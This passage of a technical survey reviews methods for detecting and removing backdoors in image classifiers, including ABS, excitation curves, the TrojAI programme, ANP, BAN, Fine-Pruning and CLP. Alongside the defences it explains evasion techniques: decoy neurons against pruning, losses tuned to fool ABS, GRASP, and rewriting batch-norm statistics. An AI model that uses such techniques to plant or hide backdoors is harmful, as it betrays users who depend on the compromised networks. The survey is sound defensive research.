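Liu and colleagues argue that one image per class is enough. Images of an ordinary class occupy a limited region of the space of activations, but if a trigger works on any image, the region that the network assigns to the target class must extend across that space. Raising the right neuron's activation should therefore eventually bring any clean image into the target region.

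ABS scores each neuron by how far it can raise one class on all images of other classes. The elevation of class $c$ by neuron $n$ is

$$E_c(n) = \min_{x \notin c}\Big(\max_v Z_c(v; x) - \ell_c(x)\Big),$$

where $v$ is the neuron's new activation and $\ell_c(x)$ is the logit without stimulation. The minimum excludes neurons that raise the class on only some images. The neuron's score is its largest elevation minus its second largest, which favours neurons that raise a single class. In one CIFAR-10 network, for instance, a benign neuron raised two classes by similar amounts, while a backdoor neuron raised only the target. ABS keeps the ten neurons with the highest scores.

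In the invented networks, each neuron's output weights connect it to only one class, so the second elevation is always zero. The table gives the scores if the stimulation stops at an activation of 6.

| Neuron | Class it raises | Score, backdoored network | Score, benign network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | B | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | T | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 4 | T | 16.8 | 2.8 |

Neuron 4 ranks first in the backdoored network, but the scores of the neurons for ordinary features of A and B are not much lower. In the benign network, three such neurons score 11 or more, so there is no obvious cut-off between a backdoor neuron and an important ordinary one.

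### Building a trigger for each candidate

To confirm a candidate, ABS looks for a change to the image that produces the high activation. For a patch, it learns a pattern and a mask by gradient descent. The loss for an image $x$ and its altered version $x'$ is

$$w_1\,\Delta_{\text{others}} - w_2\, z_n(x') + w_3 \sum m - w_4\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x').$$

Here $z_n(x')$ is the candidate's activation, $\Delta_{\text{others}}$ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, and $\sum m$ is the size of the mask, which carries a heavy extra penalty above a set limit. SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images look. It matters mainly for filter triggers, where ABS learns a transformation instead of a patch. This transformation combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of the surrounding pixels, which is enough to imitate simple filters.

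The search holds the other neurons' activations fixed because the stimulation step did too. In a well-trained network, a part of the image that excites one benign neuron usually affects several others, so Liu and colleagues expect the search to fail for benign candidates. They expect it to succeed for a backdoor neuron because the trigger has to work whatever else is in the image.

One of their examples, from a backdoored digit classifier, shows that a neuron may affect the logit only at activations that images never produce. A benign neuron and a backdoor neuron had similar stimulation functions, so both were candidates. Over all clean and triggered images, the benign neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, which was too low to affect the logit. A triggered image raised the backdoor neuron's activation to 10.4.

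ABS uses 30% of the available images to build the trigger and the rest to measure how often the trigger changes the prediction to the suspected target class. It compares this success rate with the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons and reports a backdoor if the candidate neuron's rate is an outlier.

A trigger that works is stronger evidence about the network as a whole than about the candidate neuron, because a pattern that excites one neuron can also excite others that account for most of the effect. On average, Liu and colleagues found two to eight neurons per network whose triggers worked about equally well. Pruning these neurons in combinations would show which ones the backdoor depends on.

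### The test on 321 networks

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 benign networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. Most of the backdoored networks had one of nine triggers: five patches, two faint patterns spread over the image, and the Nashville and Gotham filters. For patches and filters, they poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data. Seven more networks came from earlier papers, including the three backdoored U.S. traffic-sign networks from *BadNets*.

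The table gives the success rate of the best trigger ABS could build, averaged over the networks with each type of trigger. For benign networks, it gives the highest rate any of them reached.

| Dataset | Benign networks, highest | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4 architectures) | 60–80% | 90–100% |
| German traffic signs (3 architectures) | 33–65% | 93–100% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 90–100% |
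| Faces | 10% | 100% |
| Age of a face | 38% | 100% |
| U.S. traffic signs | 5% | 77–98% |

The two groups do not overlap on any dataset, but the margin is thin on CIFAR-10. With one image per class, there are only ten images, so 80% and 90% differ by a single image. Of the 20 benign networks with a VGG architecture, only two reached 80%. The benign results for the last four datasets come from one network each.

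The paper reports a "detection rate" above 90% in most cases, but this is the average success rate of the recovered triggers, not the share of backdoored networks that ABS flagged. For Neural Cleanse, the rate is the share of networks in which it named the right target class, so the comparison is uneven. On CIFAR-10 with patches and faint patterns, Neural Cleanse scored 7% to 27% with one image per class and 60% to 73% with the full training set, while ABS scored 98% to 100% by its own measure. The triggers covered about 6% of the image, and Neural Cleanse was already starting to fail at that size. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, it found all the triggers that covered 4% or less.

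Activations and logits differed between backdoor neurons and the other candidates, as expected. In the CIFAR-10 networks with a VGG architecture, the triggers built for backdoor neurons increased those neurons' activations by nearly 11 times the original value and raised the highest logit from −0.43 to 9.17. For the other candidates, activations increased by about 6 times the original value, and the highest logit reached only 0.93.

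An ABS scan took 2 to 21 minutes per network on CIFAR-10 and 82 minutes on ImageNet. The face network, with 2,622 classes, took about five hours, nearly all of it spent on stimulation. Neural Cleanse has to search separately for every class and did not finish the face network in 96 hours. On the larger networks for German traffic signs, Neural Cleanse took 4 to 14 hours, compared with 4 to 26 minutes for ABS.

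### When stimulation finds the wrong thing

Some benign CIFAR-10 networks had high scores, which shows how confirmation can fail. Some of the "triggers" recovered from them look like deer antlers, and pasting these onto other images made the network predict "deer". Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some of these networks had learned to rely on antlers to recognize deer. An attacker could use this shortcut much like a backdoor, even though nobody planted it.

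Such cases are hard to judge when no one knows whether the network has a backdoor. Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection, half trained to estimate age and half to recognise gender. One pattern made an age network assign 88.1% of test images to the 25–32 group. The other age networks scored 57% or less, so this network stands out. Another pattern made a gender network classify 85.9% of test images as female, but other gender networks scored as high as 83%, so this result is weak evidence of a backdoor. A network with only two classes is also easier to push into one of them.

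Recovered triggers work less reliably when the real trigger is much larger than the mask's size limit. With the limit at 6% of the image, they succeeded every time when the real trigger covered up to 10%, but only 33% to 58% of the time when it covered 14% or more. When the limit was at least as large as the real trigger, success was at least 85%. A defender can raise the limit, but a larger mask also gives the search more room to produce an ordinary feature of the target class, such as an antler, instead of the trigger.

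Source-specific triggers break the assumption that a trigger works on every image. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet with ten triggers, each of which caused images of one class to be classified as the next. Using five extra images per class, ABS recovered nine of the ten. But in a benign network the deer pattern now scored 100%, because it had to work on only one class of images.

ABS also stimulates one neuron at a time. If either of two neurons can activate the backdoor alone, stimulation finds both, but it can miss them if the backdoor needs both active at once. For example, if a later layer computes $\min(a, b)$ from their activations, raising $a$ has no effect while $b$ is zero.

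To test this weakness, Liu and colleagues trained networks to evade ABS. One loss made the activations within a layer more equal, and two others made clean and triggered images produce similar activations. They strengthened these losses until clean accuracy dropped by 3 percentage points or the loss was close to zero. ABS still detected all of the backdoors, but it had to build triggers for 40 candidates instead of 10. None of these attacks directly required two neurons to act together. ABS can also stimulate groups of neurons, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. This problem is worse for triggers spread over many neurons.

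### Accuracy curves for every class

Sikka and colleagues do not try to build a trigger. After ranking the penultimate neurons by counterfactual attribution, they excite more and more of them and measure how fast the network loses accuracy:

1. Choose a class $c$ and take its ranking.
2. Excite the neurons at the top of the ranking.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean images.
4. Excite the next neurons as well, and repeat until the curve is complete.
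5. Do the same for every other class.

The excitation strength is fixed at twice the largest activation of any neuron in the penultimate layer, so each step excites additional neurons without exciting the earlier ones more strongly. The paper does not specify whether this value replaces a neuron's activation or adds to it.

The largest activation in the invented networks is 3, so the strength is 6. In the backdoored network, setting neuron 4's activation to 6 brings T's logit on the A-input to 18.2, and adding 6 to the activation brings it to 19.4. Doing the same to neuron 3 in the benign network brings T's logit to 12.2 and 12.6, respectively. T has the highest logit in all four cases, and also on the B-input. Exciting a single neuron therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 33% in both networks, so this rule can't distinguish them.

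The method depends on real networks having many more neurons. Suppose the benign network recognises T with 20 neurons instead of one. Each has a weight of 0.1 to T and an activation of 3 on T-inputs and 0.2 on other inputs. The logit of T on a clean T-input is still 6. On the A-input it is 0.4, and setting one of these neurons to 6 adds only 0.58. The defender must excite ten of these neurons to change the prediction, compared with one in the backdoored network.

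In general, if the defender sets a group $S$ of neurons to the value $M$, the margin of class $c$ over the predicted class $s$ grows by

$$\sum_{i\in S} (w_{ci} - w_{si})(M - z_i).$$

Since $M$ is at least twice every activation, the growth depends mostly on the weights. A steep curve means that a few neurons have large weights to one class. A concentrated backdoor would produce this, but so would a class that the network recognises by one strong feature, such as antlers. A backdoor spread over many neurons would produce a gentle curve. The excitation is also far stronger than a trigger needs to cause, and the procedure doesn't check whether an image could cause it.

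### A detector that ignores the number and order of classes

Sikka and colleagues trained a second neural network to classify the curves, using networks already labelled as backdoored or benign. They found that picking the class with the steepest fall and applying a threshold does not carry over between networks with different architectures and numbers of classes.

The detector has two parts, a temporal encoder and a set encoder. The temporal encoder treats each curve as a time series and turns it into a short list of features. Sikka and colleagues tried a small convolutional encoder and a transformer, an architecture that compares all positions in a sequence with one another. The set encoder then takes the maximum of each feature over all the classes, and a final linear layer turns these maxima into a score. A maximum can be taken over any number of classes in any order, so the detector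 can handle 5 classes or 25, and it does not matter which one is the target. Taking the maximum also suits the problem because one suspicious class is enough to make a network suspect. However, a benign network with more classes has more chances for one of them to look suspicious.

Sikka and colleagues used four collections of networks, and about half the networks in each collection were backdoored. They generated the first collection themselves and took the others from TrojAI, whose networks classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads.

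| Collection | Networks | Classes | Architectures | Triggers | Source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered-MNIST | 810 | 10 | 3 | Two small patterns | Varies |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 3 | Polygons | All |
| TrojAI Round 2 | 1,104 | 5–25 | 23 | Polygons and filters | 1, 2 or all |
| TrojAI Round 3 | 1,008 | 5–25 | 23 | Polygons and filters | 1, 2 or all |

The networks in Round 3 also had adversarial training. Sikka and colleagues used 80% of the networks in each collection to train the detector, 10% to tune it and 10% to test it, and repeated this with five random splits.

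The detector was compared with Neural Cleanse, Cassandra and Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP). Cassandra searches for a noise pattern that makes a network misclassify most images, and trains a classifier on such patterns. ULP learns a set of test images on which backdoored and benign networks give different outputs. The scores are average AUCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Method | Triggered-MNIST | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
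|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ULP | 0.54 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Excitation, transformer, integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Excitation, convolution, integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Excitation, transformer, gradient × activation | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Excitation, convolution, gradient × activation | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

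The 2020 abstract claims consistent gains of 10% over the best earlier methods. In the table, the gain is that large only on Round 2, where the transformer with integrated gradients is 0.12 ahead of Neural Cleanse, the best of the others. On the other three collections it is within 0.02 of Cassandra, and on one of them, Triggered-MNIST, it is behind. The 2023 abstract reports that Sikka and colleagues' method is ahead by 5.8 percentage points over methods based on adversarial attacks, such as Cassandra, and 23.5% over trigger reconstruction. Those figures are closer to the differences between the 2020 averages, which are 4 and 22 points.

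The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Cassandra's code was not public, so Sikka and colleagues wrote their own version with a faster attack and only part of the original design. They treated Neural Cleanse's output as yes or no, which tends to lower AUC, though they report that using its continuous anomaly score did not help. Neural Cleanse also looks for an outlier among the classes, and Round 1 has only five classes to compare.

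The choice of encoder made a clear difference only on Triggered-MNIST. Sikka and colleagues suggest that the harder collections have too few examples of each combination of trigger and architecture for the transformer to use its greater capacity.

The detector might also learn from differences in clean accuracy rather than from the backdoor itself. In Triggered-MNIST, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 6.5 percentage points among the backdoored networks and 0.94 among the benign ones. A few backdoored networks must therefore have been noticeably less accurate on clean images, and an accuracy curve could reveal this before any neuron is excited. Testing a detector that receives only the clean accuracy would show how much this difference helps detection.

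### Where the curves do poorly

Sikka and colleagues then varied one factor at a time, using the convolutional encoder with integrated gradients. The architecture results come from Round 1 and the rest from Round 2.

| Factor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon triggers | 0.83 |
| Filter triggers | 0.65 |
| One source class | 0.55 |
| Two source classes | 0.63 |
| All classes as sources | 0.95 |
| At least 29% of training data poisoned | 0.78 |
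| Less than 29% poisoned | 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 0.92 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.86 |
| All three architectures | 0.88 |

The number of source classes has the largest effect on the method's score. The method does as well as it did on simple digit networks when the trigger works on every class, but it scores close to guessing when the trigger works on only one.

Sikka and colleagues say this is because the backdoor's pathway is more visible when it affects more classes. The margin formula suggests a more specific reason. A backdoor with one source class needs a large weight gap only between the target and that class. Exciting its neurons might then change the predictions for one class out of 20, which would lower accuracy by 5 points and leave the curve looking normal. Measuring accuracy separately for each true class would make such a drop easier to see.

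Filter triggers are harder to detect than polygons, which Sikka and colleagues attribute to filters being spread over the whole image. The response in the penultimate layer may be spread out too, which would fit the lower score, but a spread-out trigger does not guarantee this. The low score for lightly poisoned networks is more worrying in practice, because some attacks succeed with a few dozen poisoned photographs, far below the 29% threshold.

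### TrojAI since the first rounds

The three TrojAI collections have the same sizes as the programme's public training sets, so these scores do not come from its official tests. For those tests, run by the U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA, teams submitted software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran it on networks the teams could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme had produced 19,264 networks by its end, from small malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

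The programme's final report describes two main strategies for detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the network. It is fast and did best on small networks. Trigger inversion is slower, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as networks grew. The confirmation step in ABS is a form of trigger inversion in which the search is guided by the stimulation results.

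Several later methods tried to fix ABS's problems. K-Arm spends most of its search time on the classes whose triggers are shrinking fastest, and cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. Speed had become essential by the time the programme reached networks that locate several objects in an image, because the time limit was ten minutes per network and existing scanners such as ABS took an average of 50 hours.

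To address the antler problem, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, make the model assign each image to the other's class. It then finds the corresponding set for images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets largely match, the trigger is probably a natural feature of the target class. Reese and colleagues report that this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%. The check could misclassify backdoor triggers as natural features in attacks such as the input-aware one, whose triggers seem to work largely through the target class's own features.

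False positives remained a major problem throughout the programme. In object detectors without a backdoor, a scanner can often find a patch that works more than half the time, while the patch it recovers from a backdoored detector may work only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN, which won one of the object-detection rounds with an AUC of 0.926, therefore also uses the network's confidence in its predictions. Attackers can also evade scanners with GRASP, a technique developed within the programme that reshapes the network's response to triggered inputs so that a gradient search no longer leads to the trigger. ABS is probably vulnerable to this because it also uses gradients to confirm its candidates.

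A team at SRI International, where Sikka and colleagues worked, also used clean-input attribution and a set encoder to look for backdoors in agents that learn to cross a room without stepping into lava. Without exciting any neurons, the team calculated how each part of a clean scene affects the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward, then passed the results to a classifier that ignores the order of the scenes. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for this detector, and 0.98 in a later set of environments without retuning.

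## Clues from sensitivity, activation statistics and weights

Excitation raises a few suspect neurons far above their usual activations. A defender can instead use an optimiser to find the most harmful combination of small changes to all neurons at once, which requires no list of suspects. Other methods score each neuron by its activations on clean images, or by its weights alone, without changing the network. All of these methods assume that backdoor neurons have a particular property, and they fail if those neurons lack it or if many ordinary neurons share it.

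### Small changes to every neuron

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their own parameters. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply the weights $w_k$ of neuron $k$ by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias $b_k$ by $1+\xi_k$. If $h$ holds the activations of the previous layer, the neuron's activation becomes

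$$a_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^\top h + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big).$$

They then search for the changes that raise the loss on clean images most, with no change larger than a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L_{\text{clean}}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Changing a quiet neuron's weights and bias can activate it because its weighted input and bias may nearly cancel. Suppose the weighted input is 2 and the bias is −1.9 on a clean image, so the activation is 0.1. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks in magnitude by 40%, the activation becomes 2.8 − 1.14 = 1.66, more than 16 times as high. But if the weighted input and the bias are both negative, changes of less than 100% cannot activate the neuron unless changes in earlier layers alter its input.

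Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: a benign one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At the same budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one. Most of the backdoored networks' errors were predictions of the target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The benign network's errors were mainly predictions of other classes.

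To find the neurons responsible, ANP gives each neuron a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{clean}}(m\odot w,\ b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi} L_{\text{clean}}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

The left-hand term preserves clean accuracy, and the right-hand term lowers the masks of neurons that make the network easy to disturb. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.4, and pruned every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. Batch normalisation would cancel some of the changes to the weights, so in networks that use it, ANP changes the normalisation layer's scale and shift instead.

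With 500 clean images, ANP reduced attack success from over 92% to below 1% for five of six attacks, and to 3.98% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points. These results came from pruning alone, without retraining the network. When Wu and Wang left out the perturbations, no mask came close to zero and the attack kept working.

A stronger search for harmful changes did not always help. The table compares the results for a blended trigger when ANP took one step or ten to find the changes, in a network of about 4,800 neurons.

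| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Steps | Neurons pruned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% |

In the last row, ANP pruned the most neurons but left nearly a third of the attacks working. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many ordinary neurons sensitive too, so ANP can no longer distinguish them from backdoor neurons. A defender without the trigger would not notice this failure, because clean accuracy in that row was 94.28%, the highest of the four.

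The results also depended on which layer was pruned. In a small digit classifier, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the penultimate layer left attack success at 4.42% and cut accuracy to 92.48%. Either the backdoor was more spread out in the penultimate layer, or ANP ranked the neurons there badly. Either way, a search confined to the penultimate layer would have missed the two convolutional neurons whose removal nearly eliminated the attack.

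Other researchers have had mixed results with ANP. The table gives attack success after ANP in three tests on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The 2022 figures come from *Pre-activation Distributions* (Zheng and colleagues) and the 2024 figures from *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues).

| Attack | Original test (2021) | 2022 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.45% | 3.53% | 2.13% |
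| Blended | 0.46% | 5.03% | 97.24% |
| Input-aware | 0.88% | 10.61% | 0.44% |
| WaNet | – | 0.51% | 13.84% |

Both the 2021 and the 2024 tests of the blended attack used random noise as the trigger, so the type of trigger does not explain the gap. The 2024 test kept ANP's default settings. In the 2022 test, ANP also left attack success at 86.22% for an all-to-all BadNets backdoor, and at 86.98% for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

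### Detecting a backdoor with neuron noise

BAN uses the same kind of noise to decide whether a network has a backdoor at all. Noise on its own gave results that varied widely from run to run, so Xu and colleagues added a mask that divides the features in the last hidden layer into two parts. If $g(x)$ is the vector of features, $f_L$ the final layer and $y$ the true label, they minimise

$$L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big) + \lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

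The features inside the mask should be enough to recognise the correct class, and the features outside it should not. BAN then adds the noise to the network, passes only the features outside the mask to the final layer, and reports a backdoor if the wrong predictions concentrate on one class. For all-to-all backdoors, it examines the predictions for each true class separately.

The last term keeps the mask small. BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that splits the features in a similar way before reconstructing a trigger, lacks this term. Xu and colleagues found that its mask fills with ones, which leaves the remainder empty. They added the term to BTI-DBF and compared the improved version with BAN and Neural Cleanse on three architectures trained on CIFAR-10. Each row of the table covers 60 networks and shows the share that each method classified correctly.

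| Networks | Neural Cleanse | Improved BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| BadNets | 93.3% | 88.3% | 98.3% |
| Blended | 98.3% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| WaNet | 56.7% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Input-aware | 0% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| BppAttack | 15.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

The abstract gives BAN's advantage over BTI-DBF as 9.99%, but the averages in the full table, 97.22% for BAN and 86.39% for the improved BTI-DBF, differ by 10.83 percentage points. Xu and colleagues tested the original BTI-DBF only on the ResNet-18 networks, where it averaged 59.2%, compared with 98.3% for BAN.

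BAN is also faster because it does not search separately for every class. On CIFAR-10, it took 56 seconds per network and BTI-DBF took 77, or 1.37 times as long. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, BAN took about 19 minutes and BTI-DBF took about 97, or 5.11 times as long.

The size of the mask depends heavily on $\lambda$. In one example with 8,192 features, the mask's entries summed to 7,898 at $\lambda=0.7$ but only 597 at $\lambda=0.8$. Xu and colleagues used 0.75, midway between these values. A defender can check the size of the mask without knowing about any backdoor, but may have to repeat the check for each new dataset.

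BAN's mask does not identify individual backdoor neurons. The features outside the mask are supposed to be the backdoor features. In a WaNet network, they made up about a tenth of the layer, and their loss on clean images was 2.34, close to that of guessing evenly among ten classes. In a BadNets network, however, they made up nearly three quarters of the layer and recognised ordinary classes almost as well as the features inside the mask, with a loss of 0.26 against 0.21. BAN's method for removing backdoors avoids this problem by retraining the whole network to classify clean images correctly with the noise present.

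### Neurons that are dormant on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the idea that a network can learn a backdoor only because it has spare capacity. They therefore expect backdoor neurons to be dormant on clean inputs. The score of neuron $k$ is its mean activation over a set $D$ of clean inputs,

$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} a_k(x).$$

The defender prunes neurons in the last convolutional layer, lowest score first, until clean accuracy falls by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues observed three phases. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that mainly the trigger activates, and attack success falls sharply. Finally, it starts to remove neurons that the network uses to classify clean inputs.

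The tests used three networks, which recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Attack success fell only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. With the loss of accuracy limited to 4%, pruning cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat the pruning step. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the same neurons have to learn both tasks. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, with lower biases to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the decoys. In the face network, attack success stayed high until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered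 accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before.

This attack shows that a backdoor does not need dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron responds rather than whether it responds, or could suppress neurons that are active on clean inputs.

The defence counters the attack by adding fine-tuning, a short period of retraining on clean data. The table gives attack success for the ordinary attacks and the pruning-aware ones. In the traffic-sign figures, any wrong class counts as a success, which is an easier goal for the attacker.

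| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning cannot remove an ordinary backdoor because gradient descent does not update the weights of neurons that are dormant on every clean input. The speech and traffic-sign results fit this explanation, but fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor, which suggests that its neurons were at least slightly active on clean faces.

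### The largest activation in a map

A different team, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for unusually strong activations instead of weak ones. They trained an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger. They then compared three ways of reducing a channel's map $A_k$ to one number: the sum of its values, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest value,

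$$s_k = \max_{i,j} |A_k(i,j)| .$$

The trigger raised all three, but the largest value most, as expected of a small patch that affects only a few positions in the map. If all 36 positions in a map have an activation of 1 and the trigger raises one of them to 10, the sum grows by 25% while the maximum grows tenfold.

The defender prunes neurons whose largest activation exceeds a threshold. Because the real trigger is unknown, the method reconstructs one as Neural Cleanse does. Xu and colleagues began with a threshold of about 32, the largest activation on any clean image, and lowered it step by step. At a threshold of 7, attack success had fallen from 81.61% to 48.42% and accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. At 6, attack success was 42.99% and accuracy was 91.38%.

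Nearly half the attacks still worked because the method had to stop early. Some clean activations were more than four times the threshold of 7, so strong activations were not specific to the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests from *Pre-activation Distributions*, attack success stayed above 88% for six of seven attacks after this kind of pruning.

### Entropy, when the data contain triggered images

An average or a maximum discards most of the information about how a neuron's activations vary. Zheng and colleagues looked at the whole distribution. For each channel, they took the largest value in its map before the ReLU, which they call the pre-activation. The pre-activations of clean and triggered images had nearly the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in a typical benign neuron, but formed two separate groups in a typical backdoor neuron.

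A defender who has the poisoned training set can see this without knowing which images contain the trigger. Zheng and colleagues measure it with differential entropy,

$$h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz,$$

where $p$ is the density of a neuron's pre-activations $z$ after rescaling to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Of all distributions with that variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, about 1.42. A neuron with two groups therefore has a lower value.

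Suppose 10% of the images are triggered and the trigger moves a neuron's mean by six standard deviations without changing the spread. The entropy is then about 1.02. If only 1% of the images are triggered, it is about 1.32, much closer to the value for a benign neuron. The triggered and clean groups are equally far apart in both cases, but a smaller triggered group lowers the entropy less. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in their tests.

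Their entropy-based pruning removes neuron $k$ of a layer if

$$h_k < \bar h - u\,s,$$

where $\bar h$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropies in that layer. They set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny ImageNet.

This cut-off assumes that backdoor neurons are few. In any set of numbers, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of them can lie $u$ standard deviations or more below the mean, so with $u=3$ the method never prunes more than a tenth of a layer. If a fifth of the neurons carried the backdoor equally and the rest were alike, the backdoor neurons would lie only two standard deviations below the mean, and the method would prune none of them.

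Entropy-based pruning reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate after pruning was below 1% for six attacks but 17.07% for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers.

### Batch-normalisation statistics, when only clean images are available

A defender who has only clean images cannot see the second group directly. But if the training data contained triggered images, they also affected the means and variances stored in the network's batch-normalisation layers.

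Zheng and colleagues compare the stored mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ of a channel with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ that they measure on clean images. Treating both distributions as Gaussian, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$D_k = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

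The divergence is zero when the two agree. The method prunes channels whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean, with the same values of $u$ as before.

If the neuron with a six-standard-deviation shift had its own stored mean and variance, its divergence would be about 0.38 with the trigger in 10% of the training images and 0.02 with it in 1%. In practice, the signal from a small patch may be weaker, because the stored mean and variance cover every position in the feature map, not only the one with the largest activation.

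On the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, this method reduced average attack success to 3.2%, almost as low as entropy-based pruning achieved with the poisoned data. Both methods lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, but this one took 0.39 seconds, compared with 10.69 seconds for the entropy calculation. Ten clean images were enough against a clean-label attack, a blended trigger and BadNets. Refool needed more images, perhaps because its two groups lie closer together. On Tiny ImageNet, 23.79% of Refool attacks still worked.

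The comparison requires clean images that resemble the training data. Photographs from a different camera could shift many channels at once and hide the ones the trigger affected. An attacker who delivers the finished network could also recalculate the stored values on clean images alone, which would remove the mismatch. The trigger would probably still work, since the weights that detect it would not change.

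### Amplification in the weights

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) requires no images at all. A trigger is a small change to the image that causes a large change in the output, so Zheng and colleagues, in *Data-free Backdoor Removal*, expect backdoor channels to amplify changes more than others do. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ measures this. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

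holds for every pair of inputs.

Calculating the exact constant for a channel deep in a network is difficult, but there is a simple upper bound. A layer with weight matrix $W$ can stretch a change by at most $\sigma(W)$, its largest singular value, and a ReLU never stretches it. If $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, then

$$\big\|F_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \big\|w_k^{(l)}\big\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

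The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP can ignore it and compare the channels' own weights. For a convolutional channel, it arranges the weights as a matrix $W_k^{(l)}$, including the effect of batch normalisation, and takes the largest singular value. This approximates the stretching effect of the convolution, so the score is no longer a strict bound. CLP prunes channel $k$ if

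$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)},$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the layer.

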